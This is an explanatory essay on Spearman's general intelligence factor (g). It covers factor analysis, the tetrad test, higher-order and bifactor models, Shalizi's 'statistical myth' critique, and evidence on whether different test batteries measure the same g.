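# General intelligence (g) and whether it constrains minds

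## What general intelligence means, and how it could constrain a mind

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean both a pattern in mental test scores and an ability that many of them think explains it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, after he found that pupils who ranked high in one school subject tended to rank high in unrelated ones. Intelligence researchers now summarise it with a single statistical factor called g. AI researchers instead use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle many kinds of problem. Whether general intelligence limits what a mind can do depends on which of these meanings we use and on what counts as a limit.

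### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman (1863–1945) spent about fifteen years as an army officer before resigning in 1897 to study psychology in Leipzig under Wilhelm Wundt, who had founded one of the first psychological laboratories. He later taught at University College London until 1931. The new science's distance from ordinary life bothered him. Experimenters could measure the smallest difference in pitch or weight that a person could notice, but they had not established what such measurements had to do with being clever.

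In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) wanted to find the exact relation between fine sensory discrimination and what he provisionally called General Intelligence, and then use it to measure intelligence objectively. Rather than define intelligence in advance, he collected rankings on several things that might count as intelligence: examination order, examination order adjusted for age, teachers' impressions of who was bright, and common sense. To rank common sense, he interviewed the oldest child at a Berkshire village school about her schoolmates, then asked the second oldest for a separate list as a check. He tested 123 people in all, across the village school, a preparatory school for Harrow, and a group of adults.

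The lasting result came from only 22 of them, the preparatory school boys who took music lessons. Boys who ranked high in one of classics, French, English and mathematics tended to rank high in the others, as might be expected. But they also tended to rank high in music and to be better at telling two tones apart. Every pair of measures was positively correlated. Researchers have since repeatedly found that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

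After correcting for measurement error, Spearman also concluded, much more boldly, that what the sensory tests had in common was identical to what the measures of intelligence had in common, and that telling two similar tones apart was among the purest signs of it. But by 1931 he was telling a conference on school examinations that the general factor played only a very small part in distinguishing tones. Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew (2008), in *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike*, recovered his remarks from the transcripts.

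### Correlation, factors and IQ

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, a person's standing on one test exactly predicts their standing on the other. At 0, it doesn't help predict it, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Among Spearman's 22 boys, French and English correlated at 0.67. The share of the differences that two measures have in common is the square of the correlation, so here it is about 45 per cent rather than 67.

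Correlations between abilities leave plenty of room for exceptions. Spearman admitted that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually", although music correlated with every school subject at above 0.5. He saw no contradiction, because a correlation measures a tendency, and we can estimate from its size how often people will depart from that tendency.

The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, or roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. Testers calculate an IQ by rescaling a total test score so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and only about 2 per cent score above 130. An IQ therefore describes where someone stands relative to other people. A person with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent more intelligent than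 a person with an IQ of 100, because no point on the scale represents zero intelligence.

A factor is an unobserved variable that would account for correlations among observed ones. If six tests all correlate with one another, one possible explanation is that each person has a single hidden score, and each test result reflects partly that score and partly something specific to the test. Factor analysis is the family of methods for working out such hidden scores, and g, the general factor, is the single factor that accounts for as much as possible of what all the tests in a battery share. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor, which for g runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In one Scottish sample, a vocabulary test had a loading of 0.83 on g and a test of matching symbols to digits had a loading of 0.48, so vocabulary was a much better guide to a person's g.

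Some tests share more with each other than g can account for. Spearman noticed this when he compared two Latin papers with two French ones and found that each pair had something in common that the other pair lacked. A factor shared by some tests but not others is called a group factor. Verbal and spatial ability are standard examples.

IQ mostly reflects g, because adding up scores from many varied tests partly cancels out the peculiarities of each one. On the widely used Wechsler tests, total IQ correlates with estimated g at above 0.95. Researchers therefore often treat an IQ as an estimate of g, which is reasonable as long as they remember that an IQ is calculated by adding up test scores, whereas g is inferred from how those scores correlate.

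### Three things with one name

Spearman, at least sometimes, defined g strictly. Asked about basic psychological traits at a 1931 conference, he answered that g was "a score-factor and nothing more", a quantity produced by statistical operations on test results. Deary and colleagues report that he also denied there was any such thing as intelligence; there was only a general factor in it. Yet in the same answer he said that g behaves as if it measured an energy, or better a power, much as we speak of horse power, and that people can no more train it than they can train themselves to be taller. These claims about something in a person's head may be true, but they do not follow from the definition he had just given.

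Spearman was looking for something best given a separate name, a general capacity, meaning a hypothetical real property of a mind that would cause its performance on all mental tasks. In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) make the same distinction between a "psychometric g", which belongs to a population of test-takers, and a "neurocognitive g", which would be a mechanism in the brain. Researchers have proposed working memory, the speed of mental processing and the efficiency of neurons as candidates for the mechanism, while others attribute the pattern in the scores to many separate causes. Spearman's wording in 1904 allowed for both possibilities. He wrote of one common function "(or group of functions)", and a group of functions need not amount to a single capacity.

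Generality is a third concept, the range of tasks that one mind can do, regardless of what other minds can do. AI researchers mean roughly this by artificial general intelligence, which Serpico and Frixione describe as the ability to solve a variety of cognitive problems in different contexts. A researcher could assess the generality of a castaway alone on an island by giving her many different tasks and seeing how many she managed, but could not work out g from her results alone, because g concerns differences between people.

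An imaginary town shows how a population of people with very general abilities can have no g. Its thousand inhabitants are exact copies of one woman who speaks four languages, keeps accounts, repairs engines, plays the cello and learns new skills easily. If they all took a battery of mental tests, they would get the same marks on each test, so every test would have a standard deviation of zero. A correlation reflects whether people who are above average on one test are also above average on another, and nobody in this town is above average on anything. The correlations are therefore undefined (the formula divides zero by zero), and without correlations there is no g. Adding a little luck, such as a good guess, would not help, because differences that arise at random in each test are not correlated.

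The copies may still have a general capacity. Perhaps everything each copy does depends on one memory system, so that damage to it would ruin both the cello playing and the accounts. This would not show up in the test scores, because the memory system is equally good in every copy.

The opposite case is a set of pocket calculators that can only add, subtract, multiply and divide, some with faster chips than others. If we time them on each operation, the ones that are fast at one will be fast at all four. The correlations between operations will be close to 1 and the general factor will be very large, even though none of the calculators can do anything beyond arithmetic.

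Real populations fall between these extremes and show a milder version of the same effect. At Columbia University, the psychologist Clark Wissler found almost no relation between students' laboratory tests and their marks, with an average correlation of 0.06. Spearman criticized how the Columbia staff ran the tests, but he also pointed out that university students are a selected group, more alike in ability than schoolchildren, and that correlations are smaller among people who are alike. The strength of a general factor therefore depends partly on who takes the tests, not only on the abilities themselves.

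### Predictive, causal and universal constraints

"Constraint" is just as ambiguous. Someone who says that general intelligence constrains a mind might mean only that knowing a person's g narrows the range in which their other abilities are likely to fall. This is a predictive constraint. A head teacher relies on something similar when she expects a new pupil who has done well in every other subject to get decent marks in French.

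The stronger the correlation, the more the range narrows. If an ability is measured on a scale like that of IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, and correlates with g at 0.5, people with the same g will still differ in that ability with a standard deviation of about 13. This constraint is loose, because knowing someone's g changes the best guess about their ability but rules out very little. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to about 6.5, which is a fairly tight constraint, though anyone could still be an exception. (For bell-shaped scores, the remaining spread is the original spread multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation.) The constraint is looser when the measurement is careless or the people in the group are much alike.

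A causal constraint would be stronger. It holds when one ability cannot change, or cannot exceed some ceiling, without affecting the others. A woman who runs, cycles and rows uses the same heart and lungs for all three. If she takes up smoking, all three suffer. If her heart limits her running, she cannot run much farther until it grows stronger, and then her cycling will improve as well. The constraint is tight if the shared part limits everything and she cannot work around it, and loose if she can improve her running with a better stride without changing her rowing. For a mind, the corresponding question is whether training, injury or a drug can change one ability without changing the others.

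Good predictions do not answer that question. Imagine an office in which the fastest typists also make the fewest mistakes, because speed and accuracy both come with experience. The manager can safely predict that a fast typist will be accurate. But if he tells any one of them to type faster, she will make more mistakes. Speed and accuracy rise together when typists are compared with each other, but accuracy falls when a given typist speeds up. A causal constraint can also exist where g predicts nothing. The thousand copies in the imaginary town could be under a very tight constraint, with all their skills depending on one memory system, but g would predict nothing about them because they have no g.

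Psychologists disagree about how far this gap extends when the supposed cause is a latent variable such as g, which researchers infer from scores and do not observe directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that differences in such a variable may cause differences in test scores between people without the variable causing anything within a single person. They held that researchers have to model the individual's mental processes to draw conclusions about the individual. Weinberger (2015) objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the subject. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions that such models need. Birney and Beckmann similarly think that intelligence research as a whole will remain limited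 while it studies differences between people without an account of what goes on within them. On either view of causation, a causal constraint on a mind concerns what would happen in that mind if something in it changed, and test scores collected from many people on a single day do not record any such change.

The most ambitious claim is that there is a universal constraint, a limit that would hold for every possible mind, however built. One uncontroversial example of such a limit is that no mind can reliably name the top card of a well-shuffled pack without some information about where the cards lie. A more powerful mind would do no better, because it would still lack that information. A universal constraint on abilities would have to apply just as generally. It might be that any mind excellent at mathematics must be at least passable at language, or that no mind can be good at everything.

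Such a limit would be tight if it applied to tasks that people care about, at levels of skill not far above those we already see, and loose if it applied only to contrived puzzles or to levels of skill that nothing is ever likely to reach. A survey of human beings, however large, samples one kind of mind, so it cannot establish a rule for all minds, although a single clear exception would refute one.

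## How a general factor is calculated from test scores

Researchers calculate g from the correlations between tests, and they can do so without knowing what any of the tests measures. Spearman's model, which psychologists call the two-factor theory, splits a person's score on a test into a part due to g and a part that belongs to that test alone:

score = loading × g + specific part

Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The specific part of a score covers whatever affects only that test, including luck on the day. The model assumes that this part is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of any other test. Suppose music has a loading of 0.646 and a boy is one standard deviation above average on g. The model predicts that he will be 0.646 standard deviations above average in music, but this prediction is imprecise, because the music scores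 of boys with the same g will have a standard deviation of about 0.76.

If the model is right, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The correlation between two sets of scores on this scale is the average, across people, of one score times the other. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part multiplied by something unrelated to it, so they average zero. The fourth is the product of the loadings times g squared, and g squared averages 1 because g has a standard deviation of 1.

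### Six loadings for fifteen correlations

The standard worked example uses Spearman's data on preparatory school boys. The table gives the correlations he published in 1904 among four school subjects, pitch discrimination (telling two tones apart) and music. The loadings in the bottom row come from later analyses of his figures.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
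| French | .83 | | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | | |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | | | |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | |
| Loading on g | .958 | .882 | .803 | .750 | .673 | .646 |

A test's loading can't be observed directly, but it can be calculated by hand from three correlations. Under the model, multiplying the Classics–French correlation by the Classics–music correlation and dividing by the French–music correlation cancels the French and music loadings, leaving the square of the Classics loading. The result is 0.83 × 0.63 / 0.57 = 0.917, so the Classics loading is 0.958. A different trio of tests gives a different answer. Using pitch instead of French gives a Classics loading of 1.02, which is impossible because a loading is a correlation and no correlation can exceed 1. Factor analysis therefore uses a computer to search for the six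 loadings whose fifteen pairwise products come closest overall to the fifteen observed correlations.

For Classics and French, the model predicts a correlation of 0.958 × 0.882, or 0.845, and the observed correlation is 0.83. Across all fifteen pairs, the predictions miss by about 0.02 on average, which is a close fit for a model with only six numbers. The two largest errors both involve pitch, which correlates with French more than the model predicts (0.65 observed, 0.59 predicted) and with maths less (0.45 observed, 0.50 predicted).

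### The tetrad test

A computer will find best-fitting loadings for any table of positive correlations, even if a single factor describes the table badly. Spearman therefore needed a way to check whether one factor was enough. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a commentary that sides with Spearman in his dispute with the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson, explains that if there is a single general factor, the columns of the table are multiples of one another. In the boys' results, each Classics correlation should be about 1.19 times the matching English one, because that is the ratio of the two loadings. The actual ratios are 1.24 for French, 1.09 for maths, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music.

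In 1904 Spearman relied mainly on a looser sign of a general factor. He arranged the measures so that the correlations shrank towards the right and bottom of the table, and called this pattern a hierarchy. Thomson pointed out in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916) that a perfect hierarchy also needs a constant ratio between columns, and that sampling errors will disturb it in practice.

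Spearman later turned the constant ratio into a calculation on four tests at a time, the tetrad difference. Pair the four tests off, multiply the two correlations, then pair them off differently, multiply again and subtract. Under the model both products contain each of the four loadings exactly once, so the difference should be zero. Take French, English, maths and music:

(French–English × maths–music) − (French–maths × English–music) = 0.67 × 0.51 − 0.67 × 0.51 = 0

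A perfect zero owes something to luck and to rounding. Classics, French, pitch and music give a more ordinary result:

(Classics–French × pitch–music) − (Classics–pitch × French–music) = 0.83 × 0.40 − 0.66 × 0.57 ≈ −0.04

Any four tests can be paired off in three ways, so the table has 45 tetrads. The largest, from French, English, maths and pitch, is about 0.11.

With so few boys, it is hard to say whether 0.11 is near enough to zero. By the usual modern formula, a correlation of 0.5 among 22 people has a standard error of about 0.16, so a second group of boys from the same school could easily have produced 0.35 or 0.65. Spearman put the probable error of the music correlations, meaning the margin within which half of all repeat results should fall, at about 0.03, but the modern formula gives about 0.11. His table fits one general factor, but a table this noisy would also fit many other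 arrangements. Even if every tetrad were zero in a large sample, that would show only that one factor is enough to describe the correlations, since Thomson constructed similar tables from causes that included no general factor.

### Errors in the 1904 figures

Modern copies of the table match all fifteen correlations in the 1904 paper. Spearman's description of the table is slightly wrong. He wrote that, apart from the diagonal, the values always become smaller to the right and downwards, but maths correlates at 0.45 with pitch and 0.51 with music, the next column to the right. Some adjacent values are also equal where he said they decrease.

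The best-documented mistake is in a different set of data, from the village school. *Spearman's School data*, an online notebook that re-enters some of his published figures, shows that the ranking of 24 children for cleverness has two children in sixth place and none in sixteenth. Raymond Fancher noticed the error when he rechecked Spearman's calculations in 1985, and the notebook uses his correction, which moves one of the two to sixteenth. After this correction, the individual correlations differ somewhat from Spearman's, but his main finding for that school holds. He reported that the nine correlations between sensory tests and measures of intelligence averaged 0.38, and the smallest was 0.25. The recalculated ones average 0.39, and the smallest is still 0.25.

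Spearman's corrections for measurement error deserve more suspicion. Careless measurement weakens a correlation, so he divided each observed correlation by a figure for how well repeated measurements agreed. To convince readers that this worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at a target marked with numbered bands, both aiming at the same series of numbers. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives 1.0, the correct correlation between the numbers they were aiming at.

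The method is sound when the investigator has repeated measurements, but Spearman had none for pitch. He instead used a figure of 0.64, based on how well two village schoolchildren had agreed about their schoolmates' common sense. This correction raised the correlation between pitch and overall school standing from 0.68 to 0.87. In the notebook's recalculation, the two children's agreement is 0.73, which would lower the corrected correlation to about 0.82. There was also little reason to think that a tone test and children's opinions of their schoolmates are equally reliable. Much of the case for pitch as an almost pure measure of general intelligence rests on corrections of this sort. The corrected correlation between the two is 0.94, compared with a modern loading of 0.673.

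### Why larger batteries failed the test

Spearman's model assumes that any two tests have only g in common. His 1904 results for Latin and French tests already did not fit this assumption. The Latin tests correlated with each other at 0.66 and the French tests at 0.71, but the correlation between Latin and French tests averaged only 0.59. He calculated that what the Latin tests had in common overlapped by only 74 per cent with what the French tests had in common. He treated such cases as exceptions that arise when tests are too similar.

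They are hard to avoid in a battery of any size. Eleven tests yield 990 tetrads, and a single pair of similar tests is enough to spoil many of them. One Scottish sample took eleven subtests of the Wechsler adult scale. Block design (copying patterns with coloured blocks) has a g loading of 0.70 and object assembly (a kind of jigsaw) has one of 0.56, so g alone predicts a correlation of 0.39 between them. The observed correlation was 0.58. Vocabulary and general information also correlate more than g predicts. Putting the four together gives

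(vocabulary–information × blocks–assembly) − (vocabulary–blocks × information–assembly) = 0.72 × 0.58 − 0.45 × 0.32 ≈ 0.27

which is more than twice the largest tetrad in Spearman's table. The obvious reading is that people differ in spatial ability and in verbal knowledge as well as in g.

The English psychologist Cyril Burt was among the first to show, with more data than Spearman had, that a single factor left some correlations unexplained. Spearman tried for years to save the model by merging or discarding tests that resembled each other. He had some reason to, because two near-copies of one test tell us little about general ability, but this comes close to choosing the tests that give the desired result. He had reluctantly accepted group factors by the time of his 1927 book, *The Abilities of Man*. Even Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended g for much of his career, gave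 up the original procedure. Jensen (1992) called it useless for large and complex sets of tests, because it is correct only in the rare case where one factor accounts for all the correlations.

### From primary abilities to three levels

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from the group factors and left out g. In 1938 he analysed 56 tests and reported seven main "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. On this view, a person has a profile of seven scores that no single number summarises.

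Thurstone and Spearman disagreed about whether g was present in similar data, partly because the same correlations can be described equally accurately in many ways once there is more than one factor. Factor analysts can rotate the factors, which gives every test new loadings that reproduce the same correlations, just as turning the grid on a map gives every town new coordinates without changing the distances between them. Thurstone rotated his factors until each test had high loadings on a few of them and loadings near zero on the rest. He chose this rule because it makes factors easier to interpret, but it excluded a general factor, since every test has a substantial loading on a general factor.

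Thurstone at first kept his factors uncorrelated with one another. When he dropped that restriction, the primary abilities turned out to correlate positively, and researchers can apply factor analysis to those correlations just as they do to correlations between tests. Thurstone (1941), in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, did this with batteries of 60 and 21 tests and discussed a "second-order" general factor for both. His and Spearman's views had moved much closer together, though Thurstone still thought the primary abilities were more useful to measure.

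Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed in 1941 to replace g with two broad abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, which vocabulary tests measure well. A seventy-year-old may be slower at shape problems than she was at thirty but know more words, and a single score would not show this. Cattell and his student John Horn later added other broad abilities, including visual and auditory processing, speed, and fluency in recalling knowledge. They put no general factor above these abilities, and Jensen described the result as a truncated hierarchy.

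In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll restored g to the top of the hierarchy. He reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, collected by many researchers over decades, and arranged the results in three levels. Several dozen narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span, are at the bottom. Eight broad abilities much like those of Cattell and Horn are in the middle, and g is at the top. In the late 1990s other psychologists merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many publishers of intelligence tests now follow. Although the model bears both their names, Carroll thought that the evidence supported a general factor and Horn never agreed.

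Horn did not dispute that broad abilities correlate. Bryan (2020) combined 61 articles and found an average correlation between broad abilities of 0.58 to 0.65, depending on the statistical model. If these abilities all depended equally on one general factor, each would have a loading on it of about 0.76 to 0.81. So a person's broad abilities tend to be similar, but about two fifths of the variation in each would be unrelated to g.

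### Three models, one set of correlations

Psychologists now have three main ways to model a large battery of tests, and they disagree about which is right. Comparing the models with test scores does not always settle the question. A made-up example shows why. A battery has nine tests, of which three are verbal, three are spatial and three test memory. Any two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64, and any two of different kinds correlate at 0.32.

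A model with correlated factors has verbal, spatial and memory factors but no g. Each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor, and the factors correlate with each other at 0.5. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between two verbal tests and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 between a verbal and a spatial test. The predicted correlations match the observed ones exactly.

A higher-order model, the kind that Carroll's three levels suggest, keeps the same three factors and places g above them to explain why they correlate. Each factor has a loading of about 0.71 on g. Multiplying 0.71 by itself gives the correlation of 0.5 between factors, so every prediction about the nine tests stays the same. In this model, g affects a vocabulary test only through verbal ability.

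A bifactor model connects g directly to every test. It also has verbal, spatial and memory factors, which are uncorrelated with g and with one another, and represent what tests of the same kind still share once g is taken out. Each test has a loading of 0.57 on g and 0.57 on its own group factor. Two tests of different kinds share only g, so their correlation is 0.57 × 0.57, or 0.32. Two tests of the same kind also share a group factor, which doubles the correlation to 0.64. This model also fits the correlations perfectly.

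No amount of this kind of data would let us choose between the three. Testing a million people instead of a thousand would only make the figures of 0.64 and 0.32 more precise.

Real correlations are less tidy, and the models can differ somewhat in how well they fit them. With three broad factors, a higher-order model and a correlated-factors model ordinarily fit equally well, because three loadings on g can reproduce any ordinary set of three positive correlations. With four or more, the correlated-factors model fits better unless the correlations between the broad factors pass Spearman's tetrad test.

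The bifactor model usually fits at least as well as the higher-order model, partly because it has fewer constraints. In a higher-order model, all tests of the same broad ability must have the same ratio of g to group factor. If a vocabulary test depends twice as much on g as on the part of verbal ability separate from g, so must every other verbal test. A bifactor model lets this ratio vary from test to test. Any improvement in fit may reflect real features of the tests, or it may reflect chance features of the sample and small overlaps in content that the researchers left out of the model. Statisticians try to correct for this by penalising models with more adjustable numbers, but there are several penalties, and they can favour different models. Researchers therefore also consider other criteria, such as which model makes psychological sense or holds up in a new sample.

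The choice between the three models matters to the question of constraint, even though they imply the same correlations for this battery. If the factors were real causes, a drug that acted on g alone would change all nine scores under the higher-order and bifactor models. Under the correlated-factors model, there would be no g for the drug to act on, and someone could perhaps improve verbal ability without changing memory.

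### How much g accounts for

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. In Spearman's data this share is 92 per cent for Classics and 42 per cent for music, and it averages 63 per cent over the six measures. That average is unusually high, probably in part because four of the six were school subjects. The average in a typical battery is about 40 to 50 per cent, and for the eleven Wechsler subtests in the Scottish sample it is 48 per cent.

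Because g concerns differences between people, it can account for half the variance in memory test scores without making up half of anyone's memory. A person who lost g would not necessarily remember half as much.

Most loadings fall between 0.10 and 0.90, with an average of about 0.60. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern, has a loading of about 0.80. Tests that make people work on information in their heads tend to have higher loadings than tests that only ask them to hold or recall it. For example, repeating a string of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards, and solving arithmetic problems has a higher loading than plain calculation. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because some rote-memory tests have much lower loadings than reasoning tests that just as many people fail. A test's loading also depends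 somewhat on which other tests are in the battery.

The publisher of a modern IQ test typically gives about ten subtests to a large sample chosen to represent the population. It converts each raw score into a score relative to people of the same age, adds the converted scores, and rescales the total to produce an IQ. Most IQs give each contributing subtest equal weight. Researchers who want a closer estimate of g run a factor analysis and give more weight to the subtests with higher loadings.

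The choice of method makes little difference within one battery of tests. Johnson (2004) describes work by Malcolm Ree and James Earles, who extracted g from the same tests by several methods, some with a hierarchy of factors and some without. The resulting g scores correlated with one another at 0.930 to 0.999, and Ree and Earles concluded that a test's loading does not depend on the method. This agreement suggests that g is not a quirk of one technique, but it is also to be expected. When many tests all correlate positively, almost any two sensible ways of weighting and adding them will rank people in nearly the same order, whatever caused the correlations.

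Adding test scores together increases g's share of the variance. The online *G loading Notes* describe a statistic called omega hierarchical, which is the proportion of the variance in a total score that a general factor accounts for. In the made-up battery of nine tests, g accounts for 32 per cent of the variance in each test but 69 per cent of the variance in their total. The verbal, spatial and memory factors account for most of the rest, because each is shared by three tests and so cancels out less than what is specific to a single test.

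The total in that example correlates with g at 0.83, well below the 0.95 or more for Wechsler IQs. But researchers estimated the Wechsler g scores from the same subtests as the IQs, so the two scores add up the same marks in different ways, and both may include some of what the group factors contribute. Two people with the same IQ can therefore differ in g, because the one with lower g can make up the difference with, for instance, an unusually good memory.

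## Whether the factor shows that a general capacity exists

If people had a general capacity, their test scores would correlate, and researchers could calculate a g from the correlations. But if researchers would get a g anyway, finding one tells us little. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued this in a long blog essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scores on mental tests all correlate positively, because psychologists design and choose tests that do.
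2. Whenever a set of measures all correlate positively, factor analysis yields a general factor on which every measure has a positive loading.
3. That factor often accounts for a large share of the variance, even if the correlations are random numbers.
4. Many different sets of causes, including some with no general capacity among them, produce positive correlations.
5. So a large g in test scores is no evidence of a general capacity.

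This leaves open whether a general capacity exists. Shalizi compared g to a watch that has stopped at twelve. It may be noon, but the watch is not evidence that it is.

Shalizi also wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had made any case for g except from factor analysis. This was unfair because, as a blogger who defends g replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Jensen's 1998 book on g has nearly 700 pages, most of them about other evidence, such as genetics, brain physiology and reaction times. Shalizi did answer the genetic evidence, by arguing that a trait can be heritable without being a single thing. Genetic differences account for about 80 per cent of the variation in people's height and about 50 per cent in their blood triglycerides (a type of fat). The sum of each person's height and triglyceride level would be heritable too, but it would be meaningless.

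### Why positive correlations always produce a general factor

If every correlation in a table is positive, one factor accounts for more of the variance than any other, and every test has a positive loading on it. The claim about positive loadings follows from the Perron-Frobenius theorem, and Shalizi's critic accepts it.

To find the first factor, a computer in effect looks for the weighted total of the tests that spreads people out the most. The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger spread. Suppose two tests each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. If both get a weight of 0.71, the total has a variance of 1.5. If one of them gets a weight of −0.71 instead, the variance is only 0.5, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the difference between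 people. However many tests there are, if they all correlate positively, a total with some positive and some negative weights varies less than the same total with the minus signs removed. So the weights that spread people out the most are all positive, and every test correlates positively with the resulting total.

A general factor can also appear in measurements that have nothing to do with minds. Shalizi ran a similar analysis on ten attributes of different models of car. The first factor correlated positively with price, engine size, weight, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy. The factor is a useful summary of how big a car is, but no single part of the car makes it big in all these ways.

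The theorem shows that g will appear whenever mental test scores correlate positively, so the appearance of g is not a separate finding from the correlations. The theorem does not explain why the scores correlate positively.

### How large a factor random numbers produce

The theorem also leaves open how much of the variance the first factor accounts for. To investigate this, Shalizi had a computer draw correlations between five imaginary tests at random from between 0 and 1, and discarded any table of correlations that no real set of scores could produce. The first table he kept had correlations from 0.002 to 0.823. He generated matching scores for 1,000 imaginary people and ran a standard factor analysis. A single factor accounted for 56 per cent of the variance.

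He then repeated this with 1,000 random tables, and tried other ranges of correlation and a sixth test:

| Range of correlations | Number of tests | Average share of variance for one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 47% |
| 0 to 1 | 6 | 43% |
| −1 to 1 | 5 | 40% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 29% |
| −1 to 0 | 5 | 29% |

According to Shalizi, g usually accounts for about a third of the variance in real test batteries, within a range of a quarter to two thirds. A single factor accounted for a similar share in his random correlation tables. Even when every correlation was negative, one factor accounted for 29 per cent, although the tests could not then all have had positive loadings on it.

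The size of a general factor is mostly a measure of how strong the correlations between tests are, which makes these results less surprising. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, then each test has a loading of √r and the factor accounts for a share r of the variance. Random correlations between 0 and 1 average about a half, and those between 0 and 0.5 average about a quarter, which is close to the shares of variance Shalizi found.

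Random tables are a poor match for real batteries, though. The share fell when Shalizi added a sixth test, and real batteries often have ten or more, so we can't use his figures to estimate the share expected by chance among eleven Wechsler subtests. As he pointed out, a single factor also fitted his first table badly, predicting a correlation of 0.52 between two tests when the real one was 0.24. A single factor usually fits real batteries badly too, but the misfit is more orderly because of their group factors.

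### Whether test makers create the correlations

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that psychologists make the correlations positive themselves. Shalizi guessed that nobody would now accept a new intelligence test unless it correlated well with established ones, so a test of some unrelated kind of intelligence would be rejected. His first random table shows how such selection could increase the general factor's share of the variance. When he dropped the one test of the five with a loading of only 0.28, that share rose from 56 to 68 per cent, though the other four tests had not changed.

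If selection of this kind explained the positive manifold, psychologists who set out to measure separate abilities should have produced tests that do not correlate. Shalizi's critic describes several such attempts. Richard Woodcock and his colleagues regarded g as a statistical artefact and designed the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery to measure nine broad abilities. All 29 subtests correlated positively, at between 0.046 and 0.728. Carroll reanalysed the results and found that most of the subtests loaded more highly on g than on the broad abilities they were designed to measure. The makers of another battery, the CAS, also rejected g and set out to measure four separate mental processes. Researchers who analysed it together with a later Woodcock-Johnson edition could not statistically distinguish the two batteries' general factors.

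Tasks from outside the testing tradition also load on a general factor. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised his tasks to find out how all children's thinking develops, and took no interest in which children were better at them. In a 1985 study, 150 children did 27 of these tasks, and every task loaded at least 0.32 on a general factor. However, the sample included unusually many children with mild intellectual disabilities, which probably made the correlations stronger than they would be in an ordinary classroom.

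J. P. Guilford, an American psychologist who proposed as many as 160 separate abilities, came closest to finding an exception to the pattern of positive correlations between mental tests. He reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, and correlations shrink in a selected group. In Shalizi's random data, for example, the correlation between two tests fell from 0.24 to 0.02 when he kept only the imaginary people who scored above 120 on one of them. Alliger corrected Guilford's results for problems like this in 1988, and all the correlations came out positive.

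These cases come from a blogger who strongly favours g, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that test makers created the positive manifold. The selection of tests may still make g look larger than it would in a fairer sample of human abilities. The blogger excludes the skills of athletes and dancers because they have little intellectual content. That seems reasonable, but it makes the claim that "all mental abilities correlate" depend partly on a judgement about which abilities are mental.

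### Whether different batteries measure the same g

If g depended on which tests psychologists chose, different batteries should produce different g's. Shalizi wrote that factors from different batteries would agree only "by sheer luck". Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues had already checked this in *Just one g* (2004), using the scores of 436 adults who took 42 tests during a week of assessments. Most were twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' spouses. Fourteen tests came from a battery that Cattell had helped to design, 17 from an expanded version of a battery for research on families in Hawaii, and 11 from the Wechsler adult scale. Some tests were similar, but no two batteries contained the same task.

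The researchers worked out broad factors and a g for each battery separately. They then combined the three models and estimated the correlations between the three g's, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

These are correlations between factors in a model. People's total scores on different IQ tests typically correlate at about 0.8, because measurement error and narrower abilities also affect the totals. The model removes these influences by comparing the correlations between batteries with the correlations within them. Suppose every test has a loading of 0.6 on its own battery's g, so that two dissimilar tests from the same battery correlate at 0.36. The two g's must then correlate at 1 if tests from different batteries also correlate at 0.36, and at 0.5 if they correlate at only 0.18.

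The sample was atypical, with an average IQ of 118.5 by the standards of 1955 and a standard deviation of 19.8 rather than 15. A wider spread of scores tends to strengthen correlations between tests. Johnson and colleagues also left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not think it directly relevant to cognitive ability, which is the kind of choice that worried Shalizi.

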